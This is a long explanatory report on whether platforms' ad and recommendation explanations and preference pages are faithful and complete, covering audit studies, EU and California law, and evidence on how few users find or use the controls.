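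Some explanations were always generic, such as "This video is popular in your country", an example given by Mousavi and colleagues. That can be true without explaining why TikTok chose one popular video over another. But a generic reason may sometimes be the real one. Mosnar and colleagues summarise an earlier study which found that TikTok personalised only around 30–50% of videos based on a user's interests and interactions. Popularity could explain many of the rest more accurately than anything about the viewer.

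Even the personal reasons were vague. A reporter at dot.LA, a technology news site, looked up the reasons for one video and found only "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The similarity might have been recipes, which the reporter often sent to friends, but it might also have been the Christmas song in the video or its number of likes. A user can't easily disprove such a reason or use it to change future recommendations.

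More specific reasons may be possible. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) developed a way to model how a feed responds to a user, tested it on data from real users and automated accounts, and argues that it could generate fine-grained explanations. The model relies on features the researchers chose because they seemed intuitive, so its explanations would still be an outsider's reconstruction of TikTok's system. TikTok could presumably do better because it has access to the system.

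TikTok may also have changed since the audit. Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce two other TikTok audits and found that results often held only in the short term. In one of those audits, following an account had the strongest effect on recommendations, but in early 2025 the time spent watching a video had the strongest effect. Mosnar and colleagues did not repeat the test of explanations, so the 34% is evidence only about TikTok in 2024 or earlier.

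### Explanations that persuade

Platforms have reasons to explain recommendations besides reporting their causes. *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007) lists seven aims for explanations, including transparency (showing how the system works) and persuasiveness (convincing people to try or buy something). An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

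In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation to 78 users of the site MovieLens and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A bar chart of the ratings given by similar users scored highest. A statement of how often the site's past predictions had been correct scored almost as high, although it gave no reason for recommending any particular film.

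That statement might help someone decide whether to rely on the site. But the study measured how much people wanted to see the film, and a high score on that measure is not evidence that the explanation was faithful. A company that tests several messages and keeps the one that gets the most clicks could end up with a persuasive message that has little connection to the system's reasons, even if nobody there intended to deceive anyone.

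People can be persuaded by a reason that tells them nothing. Andreou and colleagues cite an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a genuine reason, though everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. Andreou and colleagues describe this result as being about trust, but the experiment measured whether people agreed to the request. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

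This experiment is only an analogy for ad messages, since standing aside for a stranger is different from judging a platform. Still, it supports a warning Andreou and colleagues take from Weller (2017), that platforms could win people's trust with useless explanations. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation gives the real reasons. For example, "You commented on similar videos" may well satisfy someone who comments often and doesn't check.

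### What European law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, covers ads, while recommendations have separate rules. A platform must make clear to each person who sees an ad that it is an ad, on whose behalf it is shown, and who paid for it if that is someone else. The platform must also provide "meaningful information" about the "main parameters" used to determine who sees the ad and, where applicable, how to change them. This information must be easy to reach directly from the ad.

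The recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the law, go further. In the Council of the EU's text, they call for "meaningful explanations of the logic used", including the main profiling criteria and whether the ad was contextual (matched to the content around it). This part of the Act exempts most small companies.

The lender's message to Ruth would probably fall short of this standard because it omits the criterion that did most to single her out. But Article 26 does not define how many parameters count as "main" or how a platform should rank them, so a platform could argue that a short message is enough. The wording has one advantage over Facebook's old approach, which is that it refers to the parameters that determine who sees the ad, whoever chose them, and so appears to cover audiences found by the platform's own models.

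Article 26 also bans ads that rely on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. The ban does not cover debt. A message that names only a common attribute could help hide a violation from the person affected.

The rule for recommendations is weaker in that it does not require platforms to give a reason for each video. Article 27 requires them to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the Act as the first supranational regulation to address the transparency and controllability of these systems. But TikTok could comply with Article 27 by providing a good general description and no individual messages, and the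 article sets no specific standard for the messages that TikTok chooses to provide.

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under a special regime (Peers, 2026). It can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, but its best-known cases have concerned other duties. The news service MLex reported that the first fine went to X, over the design of its blue ticks, its public archive of ads, and researchers' access to data. In 2025, the Commission also made binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, some of which covered the transparency of its advertising and recommendations. Those commitments concerned future conduct and did not establish whether particular explanations had been true.

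Actions in late 2026 continued to focus on harm. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected that TikTok's recommendations can draw people into "rabbit holes". On 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam ads. Neither preliminary finding is about whether the platform's explanations were faithful.

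Reviews of the law's effect on advertising have also focused on other measures. In July 2026, France's regulator Arcom published an analysis of the public ad archives that the Act requires, which are separate from the messages that individual users see, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, the European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) concluded that the Act had so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm.

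## What did the preference pages leave out?

Facebook's preference page left out every attribute that the company obtained from data brokers. In tests of Google's page, health topics were missing even while health-related ads kept appearing in the test browsers on different sites. Nobody outside a platform can read everything it holds about a person, so researchers looked for an attribute or behaviour that influenced the ads but didn't appear on the page. One such case proves that a page is incomplete but doesn't show how much is missing, and none of these studies estimates the percentage.

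### Buying ads for attributes the page doesn't list

If advertisers can reach someone through an attribute that is not on that person's page, the page is incomplete. Andreou and colleagues tested whether Facebook's pages were incomplete in this way, using the same volunteers whose ads they were recording. Their extension also copied each volunteer's preference page once a day.

The researchers first compared the pages with the messages attached to ordinary ads. Across 24 people, the messages listed 205 attributes that were missing from every saved copy of the person's page. Of these, 55 were profile details such as schools, languages or relationship status. The total may be too high, because the average page gained or lost about 11 entries a day, so an attribute could have been added and removed between two copies.

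The researchers then bought ads aimed at attributes missing from a volunteer's page. Two of the six campaigns using data-broker attributes reached a volunteer. Because Facebook could widen an advertiser's audience, the researchers counted a success only if the ad's message also attributed the targeting to broker data. Two of four campaigns using profile details and languages also succeeded, but people could find most of those details elsewhere in their accounts, which they could not do for the broker attributes.

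Two successes is a small number, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. ProPublica's *Facebook Isn’t Telling You How Much It Really Knows About You* compared the brokers' categories with tens of thousands of interests that Facebook had shown to users and found no broker data among them. The gap was large, since brokers supplied about 45% of the ready-made attributes on Facebook's US menu for advertisers.

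Facebook said it deliberately left these attributes off the page because it had not collected the data itself. In a statement quoted in IBTimes' *Facebook Privacy*, a spokesperson added that the message on an ad tells people when they are in a data provider's audience and links to the provider's opt-out. That helps people who have already received such an ad, but the message named only the broker, not the attribute. Finding out more could mean giving away more data, since Acxiom, one of the brokers, asked people for the last four digits of their social security number before showing them what it had gathered.

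Popular Science reported that in March 2018 Facebook announced the end of the broker programme. So Facebook dealt with the gap by dropping the data rather than displaying it.

The page was also vague about where its entries came from. Facebook gave a reason for each interest, but about 97% of the 9,929 reasons that Andreou and colleagues collected were too vague to trace to a particular action. In most cases, Facebook said only that the person had liked a page or clicked on an ad "related to" the interest, without naming the page or ad. If Ruth's page attributes "Family" to an ad she clicked on, she can't tell which ad it was or how to avoid the same inference next time.

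The reasons Facebook gave for its inferences may well have been true. When the researchers created a new account and liked 22 pages about politics and television, Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to page likes. But the preference page kept no history, so a person who visited it in June could not see what Facebook had inferred in May.

### Changing what a browser does

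Researchers can also test a preference page without an advertising account. They give a browser a known history, then check whether its ads reflect something the page leaves out. Tatar (2012) tried this on Google, AOL, Yahoo and BlueKai in *Validating the Veracity of User Data Collected and Disclosed by Ad Networks*, and also published the work as a paper with Craig Wills that year.

For each company, Tatar visited the same 15 websites every day for ten days, performing set actions such as searching a health site for "skin cancer". Tatar checked the preference page after each visit and recorded the ads throughout. Some of the Google results were as follows.

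| Site or search | Listed on Google's page | Related ads on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota's website | Yes, but often missing | Yes |
| Search for "Miami" | No | Yes |
| Search for "skin cancer" | No | Yes |
| A site about gay life | No | Suspected |
| LinkedIn | No | No |
| Yelp | No | No |

One cancer-related ad appeared on the technology page of a news site, where the surrounding articles could not account for it. The browser's traffic showed that the health site had passed the words "skin cancer" to DoubleClick, Google's ad-serving company, so Google could have learned of the search that way. When Tatar repeated the sessions with third-party cookies blocked, which kept ad companies from using them to recognise the browser across websites, Google showed no ads related to the earlier browsing. This suggests that the ads resulted from tracking rather than coincidence.

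AOL and Yahoo did better. Tatar found no ads from either company that reflected browsing that the company's preference page left out. Yahoo listed "General Health" after visits to health sites but showed no ads based on those visits. BlueKai's page listed nothing related to nine of the 15 sites, but BlueKai served no ads of its own, so Tatar had none to compare with the page.

Tatar's tests were small, and Tatar judged by eye whether ads were related to earlier browsing. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran a much stronger version on Google. They started 1,000 automated browsers in batches of ten. In each batch, a randomly chosen half visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while the other half waited. All the browsers then collected ads on the *Times of India* website.

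Google's page listed no interests for any of the 500 browsers that had visited the substance-abuse sites. Yet those browsers received ads for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre, more than 3,300 times, which was about one in six of the ads they saw. The other 500 browsers received no Watershed ads.

To avoid choosing a convenient difference after the fact, the researchers trained a program on some of the browsers' ads and used it to sort the remaining browsers into the two groups. It was right 81% of the time. They shuffled the group labels within batches a million times to see how often chance would do as well. After correction for the number of experiments, the probability of a result at least that good by chance was below 1 in 20,000. Three variations on the experiment, one of them on the *Guardian* website, also found a significant difference.

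For disability, the page did change, but none of the interests it listed were directly related to disability. Browsers that had visited disability websites saw ads for wheelchairs and mobility lifts 1,076 times, and the comparison group never saw them. The tests on infertility, mental disorders and adult websites found no significant difference in the ads, but an experiment of this kind can miss a small effect, so the page may still have left something out on those topics.

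Datta and colleagues suspect that the rehabilitation ads came from remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its website. Watershed's site was one of the 100 that the browsers visited. If the ads did come from remarketing, Google may never have inferred an interest in substance abuse. It would have needed only a record that the browser had visited Watershed's site, and the preference page did not show that record either.

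### Following a page for a week

Google's list changed so often that a single visit could miss part of it. In a week-long study, Reitinger and colleagues captured participants' preference pages 46,457 times, once after every fifth web page a participant visited. For the median participant whose list was not empty at the start, the week's captures contained about a third more distinct attributes than the first capture.

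The same study found signs that Google filtered out sensitive topics. The researchers' extension used a model to assign topics to the pages each participant visited, with about 71% accuracy. Across all participants, 12% of these topics fell into categories that earlier research had classed as sensitive, compared with 3% of the topics on Google's pages. Google had trackers on websites in all 58 sensitive categories, so it could have detected the visits.

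The percentages make the gap look larger than it was for a typical person because Google's lists were longer. Google listed an average of 216 interests per participant, about six of them sensitive, while the researchers' model found 110 topics, about ten of them sensitive. The model could also have made mistakes, although the difference between the two lists was statistically significant.

Reitinger and colleagues leave open whether Google declined to put people in sensitive categories or used such categories but hid them. The page would look the same either way, so a researcher would also need to check whether the ads changed, as Datta and colleagues did. Even then, the researcher could mistake remarketing for a hidden category.

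### Requesting the data by law

Researchers can also ask people to request their own data from a platform and share the files. Wei, Stamos and colleagues (2020) did this with 231 Twitter users in *What Twitter Knows*. The files recorded which ads each person had been shown and the advertisers' targeting criteria, so the researchers didn't have to buy ads or run test accounts.

The files revealed 30 types of targeting. Several of the common ones did not depend on inferred interests, so a preference page that listed every such interest would still have left them out. Advertisers uploaded lists of particular people, asked Twitter to find users similar to their existing customers, or targeted people who had already dealt with their company. Participants found these practices among the most invasive.

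Data requests cover real users and far more ads than a researcher could afford to buy. But the platform prepares the file, so it can leave out the same attributes it leaves off its preference page. Only a test that doesn't rely on the platform's records would reveal the omission.

### Why sensitive topics are likely to be missing

Most of the gaps these studies found involved sensitive topics, but that may partly reflect the researchers' choice to test many topics that worried them. Still, Tatar's mixed list of sites gives some reason to think the pattern is real. Of the sites missing from Google's page, only the health site and the gay-life site seemed to influence the ads. LinkedIn and Yelp were also missing, but they produced no related ads. One exception to the pattern is "Miami", an ordinary search that influenced the ads without appearing on the page.

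Company policy makes such gaps likely. At the time of Tatar's tests, Google said it would not associate "sensitive interest categories", such as race, religion, sexual orientation and health, with a person's cookie or use them for interest-based ads. A rule like this keeps sensitive labels off the page, but it doesn't necessarily stop the system from using the underlying behaviour.

One defense of these omissions is that sometimes no label exists to display. Suppose Ruth visits a debt adviser's website, and the adviser then pays to show ads to recent visitors, a practice called remarketing. The system has stored her visit but has not concluded that she is in debt, so it would be wrong to add "in debt" to her page. The page could still list the visit, which is why Datta and colleagues call for displays that include remarketing.

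A platform may withhold a label from both advertisers and users. If no advertiser can select "depression", leaving it off the page hides nothing about how advertisers choose their audiences. That would justify the omission, but people can't tell from the page alone whether advertisers can select the label. Google also banned advertisers from remarketing based on health information, and Datta and colleagues believed the rehabilitation ads broke that rule. They did not accuse Google of breaking its own policies, and thought it more likely that the company had lost control of a huge automated system.

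Finally, sensitive labels may upset people or reveal private information to others who use the computer. These are real harms, especially when the label is wrong. But the ads can reveal the same information. A relative who borrows Ruth's laptop and sees a series of ads for debt advice will conclude that she is in debt, whether or not her preference page mentions it. A platform could reduce the risk by putting sensitive entries behind a password, and Ruth could then remove the wrong ones.

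### Models with no names attached

All of these defences assume that the system works with labels. Modern ranking systems often represent a person as a long list of unnamed numbers instead. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes an early version, which gives each user and each film a list of numbers, often between 20 and 100. To predict how much a user will like a film, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's number in the same position, then adds up the results. It learns the numbers by adjusting them until the predictions match the ratings people have already given.

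Some of the numbers may correspond to something recognisable, such as comedy versus drama, but others have no meaning that a person could identify. There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about interpreting any single number. In this invented example, a system describes Ruth and two ads with only two numbers each.

| | Ruth | Nappy ad | Bicycle ad | Nappy score | Bicycle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
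| Version A | (5, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 10 | 5 |
| Version B | (3, −4) | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 10 | 5 |

In version A, Ruth's score for the nappy ad is 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. In version B it is 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 10. Version B is version A with every list rotated by the same angle, which never changes a score, so both versions would show Ruth the same ads in the same order. Someone who looked at version A might call the first number "interest in babies" and conclude that Ruth has a lot of it. But in version B, the first number is higher for the bicycle ad than for the nappy ad. The information is in how the lists relate to each other, not in any single number.

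Larger systems work on a similar principle. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a network that turns a person's recent viewing and searches into one list of numbers and finds videos whose lists match it well.

A company that wants to show such a model to users has to translate it into words. It might, for example, train a second model to predict topics from the numbers, or ask a language model to summarise the behaviour that produced them. Either way, the company makes the list for display, and the ranking system may never use it. The list is likely to leave out any pattern that influences the ranking but has no everyday name.

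This also makes completeness harder to define, because we can't sensibly count how many of Ruth's numbers the word "cycling" covers. Datta and colleagues suggest an ideal that avoids this problem: if a page revealed everything used to choose ads, two people with identical pages would not see systematically different ads at the same time and in the same context. Outsiders could test this without knowing how the system represents people. A short list of topics would probably fail this test, because many people with the same ten interests behave differently in ways that affect which ads they click on.

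### Rights to see and correct inferences

On paper, European law entitles people to see more than preference pages show. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, states in its guidelines on access that this includes data a company has inferred. A full answer to an access request therefore generally has to include inferences, but a download tool built for the separate right to move data to another service can leave them out, because that right covers only what the person provided.

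A copy of Ruth's numbers would be useless to her, but the right to an explanation is narrower than the right to a copy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of someone who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check must explain, in an understandable way, which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and most ads and video recommendations probably don't qualify.

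In late 2025, Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to give the privacy campaigner Max Schrems full access to the data it held on him, including its sources, recipients and purposes, which is much more than a list of interests.

Article 16 gives people the right to correct inaccurate data, but it is harder to apply to a prediction. European regulators say in their guidelines on profiling that the right covers categories a company has assigned to someone. In one of their examples, a clinic's software puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient stays healthy, the label is not necessarily inaccurate, because it meant only that the disease was likely. The patient may still add a statement to the record.

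In March 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Deldits* that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which they were collected. The case concerned the gender recorded for a refugee in Hungary, not advertising. The same principle could help either Ruth or a platform. "New Parents" is false as a description of her, but a platform could argue that the label's only purpose was to predict who might buy nappies.

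California reached a similar position on access. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that the right to know what a business has collected about a person includes inferences the business made itself, if it used them to build a profile. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but it must justify withholding an inference as a trade secret. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. The state's right to deletion is narrower. It covers information collected from the person, so a business could argue that it doesn't have to delete "New Parents" because it inferred this about Ruth rather than collecting it from her.

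## How many people looked, and how many corrected anything?

Most people probably never corrected anything on a preference page, because most did not know the page existed. In the study that followed users furthest, 17% of US participants said they had edited their interests on Google's and Facebook's pages. The share among the general public was probably much lower.

To correct an inference, a person has to learn that the page exists, open it, and change something. Platforms keep adding new inferences, so the person also has to come back.

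### Knowing about the page, opening it and editing it

The best evidence is about awareness. In 2018, Hitlin and Rainie surveyed US Facebook users and asked whether they had known about Facebook's list of their interests and traits before the survey sent them to it. Of all users, 74% had not known and 12% had. The survey did not ask users whose page listed nothing. Among those with a list, 84% had been unaware of it, although Facebook had launched the page four years earlier.

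Bashir and colleagues also asked participants in the United States and Pakistan whether they had visited or edited their ad-preference pages. Depending on the country and platform, 48–68% had not heard of the page, and 72–91% had never visited it. None of the Pakistani students reported editing theirs. The data brokers' pages were even less likely to attract visitors, since 94–98% of participants had never heard of BlueKai or eXelate.

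For every 100 users of Google or Facebook in that study, the figures work out as follows.

| Step | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the page | 32 | 52 |
| Had visited it | 9 | 28 |
| Said they had edited it | 0 | 17 |
| Kept it up to date | Not measured | Not measured |

The highest figure at one step may come from Google's page and the highest at the next from Facebook's, so neither column describes a single group of 100 people. If every step went as well as it did anywhere in the study, 48 of 100 people would never have heard of the page, 24 would have heard of it without visiting, 11 would have visited and changed nothing, and 17 would have made edits. More people would drop out at the first step than at the next two combined.

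The 17% amounts to about 23 people, and there is good reason to think it is too high. Those people rated the interests on their pages much as the Pakistani participants did, who had edited nothing, although removing wrong entries should have left them with interests that suited them better. Bashir and colleagues suggest that the US participants may have exaggerated how often they edited, that they may have changed only a few entries, or that the platforms may have added more irrelevant interests afterwards. Only exaggeration would make the 17% itself wrong, since under the other two explanations people did edit their interests but their edits had little effect.

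The participants were also unusual. They were willing to install a browser extension that copied their browsing history, 65% of them were men, and only 5% were 45 or older. At least 32% of every group had heard of the page in question, compared with about 14% of the Facebook users with a list in Hitlin and Rainie's survey. The two surveys used different wording, but a gap this large suggests that Bashir's participants knew more about ad settings than most people do.

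### What the logs recorded

Logs of what people did are better evidence than their memories, but usually only the platform has them. Google released some early figures. In December 2009, nine months after Google launched its preference page, its deputy general counsel, Nicole Wong, said tens of thousands of people visited the page each week. According to ClickZ's *Few Google Users Are Opting Out of Behavioral Targeting* (2009), for every visitor who opted out of targeting altogether, four edited their interests and ten did nothing.

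Alma Whitten, Google's lead privacy engineer, gave Congress the same ratio in July 2010 and called the data preliminary. According to Whitten's testimony, printed in *Senate Hearing 111-1038*, the people who edited had stayed opted in, so the three groups do not overlap. Out of every 15 visitors, then, four edited (27%), one opted out (7%) and ten changed nothing (67%).

ClickZ estimated the number of people involved from a weekly total of 99,000 visitors, the largest that fits the phrase "tens of thousands". At most, 26,400 of them edited and 6,600 opted out each week. These numbers are small for an advertising network of Google's size. Even if the network had reached only 10 million people a week, an invented and probably very low figure, 99,000 visitors would have been about 1% of them. The total could have grown over the years as different people visited.

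Google's ratio is another reason to doubt the 17%. At most 28% of any group in Bashir's study had visited a given page, so if 17% of US participants had edited it, at least six in ten visitors must have done so. In Google's logs, fewer than three in ten visitors made an edit. People may forget visits on which they changed nothing, which would make editing look more common among visitors than it was.

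There is also behavioural evidence on opting out. In 2010, the US advertising industry introduced AdChoices, a programme that puts a small icon on ads. The icon leads to a website where people can opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, measured how many people used it, with transaction records from an ad exchange, a marketplace where websites sell advertising space. Only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out. (An impression is one showing of one ad.)

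By contrast, 52% of the US participants in Bashir and colleagues' survey said they had opted out of online advertising at some point. The earlier figure is based on impressions under a single programme, whereas the survey figure includes anyone who remembered ever opting out of anything, and some of them may have been thinking of an ad blocker or a marketing email. Still, the survey figure is more than 200 times the other, so what people say about their privacy habits is a poor guide to how many opt-outs are in force.

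The best figures for each step can't be reliably combined into a single estimate, because they describe different people and different pages. For example, 12% of Facebook users knew about their list, and 27% of visitors to Google's page edited it. Multiplying these gives about 3%, which could well be the true share of Facebook users who edited their list, but the calculation isn't evidence for it. The 12% had heard of Facebook's page and may never have opened it. The 27% is a share of people who had opened Google's page about nine years earlier, many of them by clicking a link on an ad, perhaps without having known that the page existed. People who click such a link may also be more eager to change something than people who have only heard of a page.

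### Coming back to the page

None of these studies measured how many people kept their page accurate over time. The work involved suggests that few did. Ruth would need about half an hour to clean up a Facebook list of average length if she spent five seconds removing each of its roughly 383 wrong or lukewarm entries. A month later, she could have another 330 changes to check, at the rate of about 11 a day that Andreou and colleagues recorded.

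Opting out could take repeated effort too. Google originally stored the choice in a cookie, so anyone who deleted their cookies also deleted their opt-out. By the time of Whitten's testimony, the company offered a browser plug-in that preserved the opt-out, but people had to know about it and install it. In Bashir's study, 100 of the 138 US participants said they cleared their cookies at least once a month. Someone with that habit and no plug-in would have had to opt out at least a dozen times a year, so people who took some care of their privacy could easily undo their own choice. If other opt-outs lapsed in the same way, this may explain part of the 0.23%.

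### Controls for feeds and recommendations

There is less evidence about controls for recommendations, and much of it concerns whether people know about them or try to use them. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) describes getting people to interact with such controls at all as a known challenge. It cites earlier work, including a study of Facebook's feed settings by Hsu and colleagues (2020) and one in which Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac asked people about Amazon's recommendation controls. Hsu's participants were also largely unaware of Facebook's ad personalisation settings and struggled to find them.

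Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* reports a 2018 survey in which many US users had never actively tried to change what their feed showed them. This measure is broader than the use of settings, since someone can influence a feed just by liking some posts and ignoring others.

### Why so few people used the controls

The best-supported explanation for the low use is that the controls were hard to find and took effort to use. Many people were also content with the defaults, or at least indifferent, but that probably explains only part of it. Resignation and the lack of a visible benefit are plausible causes too, though the evidence for them is weaker.

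In 2022, Ruth would have needed six clicks to reach Facebook's page for ad topics from her feed. She would have opened the menu under her profile picture, then "Settings & Privacy", "Settings", "Ads", "Ad Preferences" and finally "Ad Topics". She could have taken a shorter route from the menu on an ad if she had thought to look there.

In *Less is Not More*, Im, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether better routes to ad settings would help. They recruited 110 people who used Facebook at least weekly and gave them a browser extension that recorded their clicks. A fifth of the participants saw Facebook's normal design. For the others, the extension added new controls, either in the menu on each ad or in a panel at the top of the feed. Some versions linked directly to particular ad settings, and others only to general settings pages.

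All the participants then tried three tasks: reducing ads about a topic, stopping Facebook from using their activity on other sites to personalise ads, and finding an advertiser that had reached them through an uploaded list of contacts.

Direct links made the right setting easier to find in all three tasks. In the hardest task, which involved the contact lists, a panel with direct links raised the share who found it from 22.7% to 63.6%. The location of the controls mattered less and made a significant difference to finding the setting only in that task. Direct links also saved effort. In the task about ad topics, the median participant made 11 clicks with them and 16 with links to general pages.

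This is strong evidence that poor menus stop people who are trying to change a setting. It is weaker evidence of how many would try without being asked, because the researchers paid the participants and told them what to look for. In early pilots, people scrolled straight down the feed, and many missed the new controls until the researchers gave them more instructions. Participants didn't notice white and grey versions, so the researchers made the final design bright blue.

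Before the experiment, 90% of the participants had never seen the page for ad topics, although Facebook had redesigned it earlier that year. And 95% had never seen the page that lists what other websites and apps tell Facebook about them.

Finding a setting was often not enough. Of the 52 people who found the contact-list setting, 41 recognised it as the right one, and only 18 identified an advertiser that had used such a list to reach them. One participant was surprised by how many companies were listed, checked a few and planned to finish later. Another found so many art-related ad topics that they did not turn them all down. These comments suggest that long lists put people off, but Im and colleagues did not compare long lists with short ones, so how much length matters is unclear.

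Fifty participants clicked the switch that controls ads based on activity elsewhere, and five of them appear to have turned those ads on by mistake. The switch was labeled "Not Allowed", which described the current setting, and at least one participant clicked it to refuse the ads but allowed them instead. Counts of edits, including Google's, may therefore contain some that people did not mean to make.

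People who used the page about activity on other sites and apps also mentioned effort. One participant in *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022) complained of "too many screens to click through". Only 5.3% of the comments criticized the effort needed to withdraw consent, but they came from people who had already reached the page, so the figure excludes anyone who gave up in the menus.

Even people who find a control may reasonably decide not to use it. *The Illusion of Control* reports that using the existing controls on social media feeds made little difference to how satisfied people were with their feeds. It also points out that people can't easily judge whether a control has worked, since they don't know what the feed would have shown otherwise. Several people in *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* noticed that Facebook's control only disconnected the data from their account and did not stop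 the company from collecting it.

Resignation is harder to measure. Some participants in the same study felt they had to give up privacy to use these services. Yet 83.3% said that after using the page they felt capable of making better privacy decisions, so for many the feeling of helplessness may not have been permanent. In Pew's survey about feeds, many users felt that ordinary people had little control over what appeared. That may be why some of them never tried to change it, but people who never try have little chance to discover what they can control.

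### Were people content with the defaults?

According to *Navigating Social Media Privacy* (Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues, 2025), platforms claim that offering settings is sufficient because users can keep the defaults they like and change the rest. On this view, low use of the settings is a sign that users are satisfied with the defaults.

Google interpreted its own figures similarly. Whitten told the senators that people appreciate transparency and control, and become more comfortable with data collection when they have both. The logs are compatible with this, since two-thirds of visitors looked at their settings and changed nothing. But a satisfied visitor and a confused one would leave the same record. The logs also don't cover the much larger number of people who never visited.

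The same hearing record contains evidence against the satisfaction theory. Joseph Turow, a communication professor, described a telephone survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Americans in which 66% did not want ads tailored to their interests. After interviewers explained how companies would track people to tailor the ads, the figure rose to around 80%. In Hitlin and Rainie's survey, about half of Facebook users were uncomfortable with the company making a list about them.

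Telling an interviewer that you dislike tailored ads takes no effort, so surveys like these may overstate how many people would act if acting were easy. Usage figures from settings pages may understate it, because they include only people who cared enough to find the pages. A better test is to show everyone the choice.

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Unless users have blocked all such requests in advance, the request appears on the screen and they must allow or refuse tracking to continue. Many refuse, though estimates of how many vary with who is counted. Users don't need to know that a setting exists or search for it, as they do with preference pages, where most people don't get past those steps.

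In *Designing Consent*, a more careful comparison, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw on websites. When the design favoured neither answer, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Many people, then, are either content to share their data or don't care enough to refuse.

But the platforms' explanation holds only if nearly everyone is content. Even if people accept all cookies 80 to 90% of the time, an invented range on the high side, the remaining 10 to 20% is far more than the 0.23% of impressions that came from people who had opted out through AdChoices. The comparison is rough because a banner concerns one website while AdChoices covers many companies, and because some people may close a banner without making a choice. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people who would refuse if asked never look for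 a way to refuse.

Farronato and colleagues also put some cookie choices behind extra clicks, and people shifted strongly towards the choices that were easier to reach. Unlike in the Facebook experiment, nobody had told these users which option to find. The extra clicks had this effect even on a banner that was already in front of people, and a preference page is usually several clicks away from anything a person came to do.

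But prompts can't easily replace preference pages. A prompt works well for a yes-or-no question about tracking, but Ruth's problem is one wrong label in a list that may contain hundreds. Facebook could ask her about that label when it shows her a nappy ad, and she would probably answer. If it asked about every entry, she would soon start dismissing the questions without reading them.

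## Did corrections change what people were shown?

Corrections often changed what people were shown, but usually by less than the control led them to expect. YouTube's "Not interested" button worked very well for test accounts that used it repeatedly, but did little for real users. In a Facebook experiment, people who asked to see fewer ads about a topic saw no significant drop in those ads. In one study of a news site, people who edited their profiles got worse recommendations.

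### "See less" on Facebook

Castleman and Korolova tested Facebook's "See less" control in early 2024 with 201 participants. They chose the topics of parenting and body weight control because people had described such ads as reviving trauma or worsening anxiety about food. They recruited 110 people who lived with a child under ten for the parenting topic, and 91 people who had dieted and listed health and fitness as a hobby for the weight topic. Most participants were therefore asking Facebook to ignore something true about them, which may be harder than correcting a mistake like the one about Ruth.

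Each participant shared eight ads from their feed at the start, seven about a week later, and seven a week after that. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" for their topic. 46 people did so for parenting and 28 for weight. The others changed nothing.

The researchers then scored every ad by hand. An ad for childcare scored 1 for parenting, an ad for a toy scored 0.5, and an unrelated ad scored 0. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

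| Topic and group | Before | Right after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Weight, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| Weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |

On both topics, people who used the control did better than those who didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant, even at the lenient threshold of 0.1 that the researchers had set. For parenting, the score fell by 2.4 points with the control and rose by 6.1 without it (p = 0.23). For weight, it rose by 7.6 points with the control and 13.2 without it (p = 0.13). These p-values are not corrected for running several tests.

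Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control was ineffective, but their data better support the weaker conclusion that any effect was too small or too variable for a study of this size to detect. With only seven ads per person in a round, a single childcare ad moved someone's score by 14 points, more than the difference between the groups. Still, the control clearly didn't stop the ads, since people who used it were seeing plenty of them a week later.

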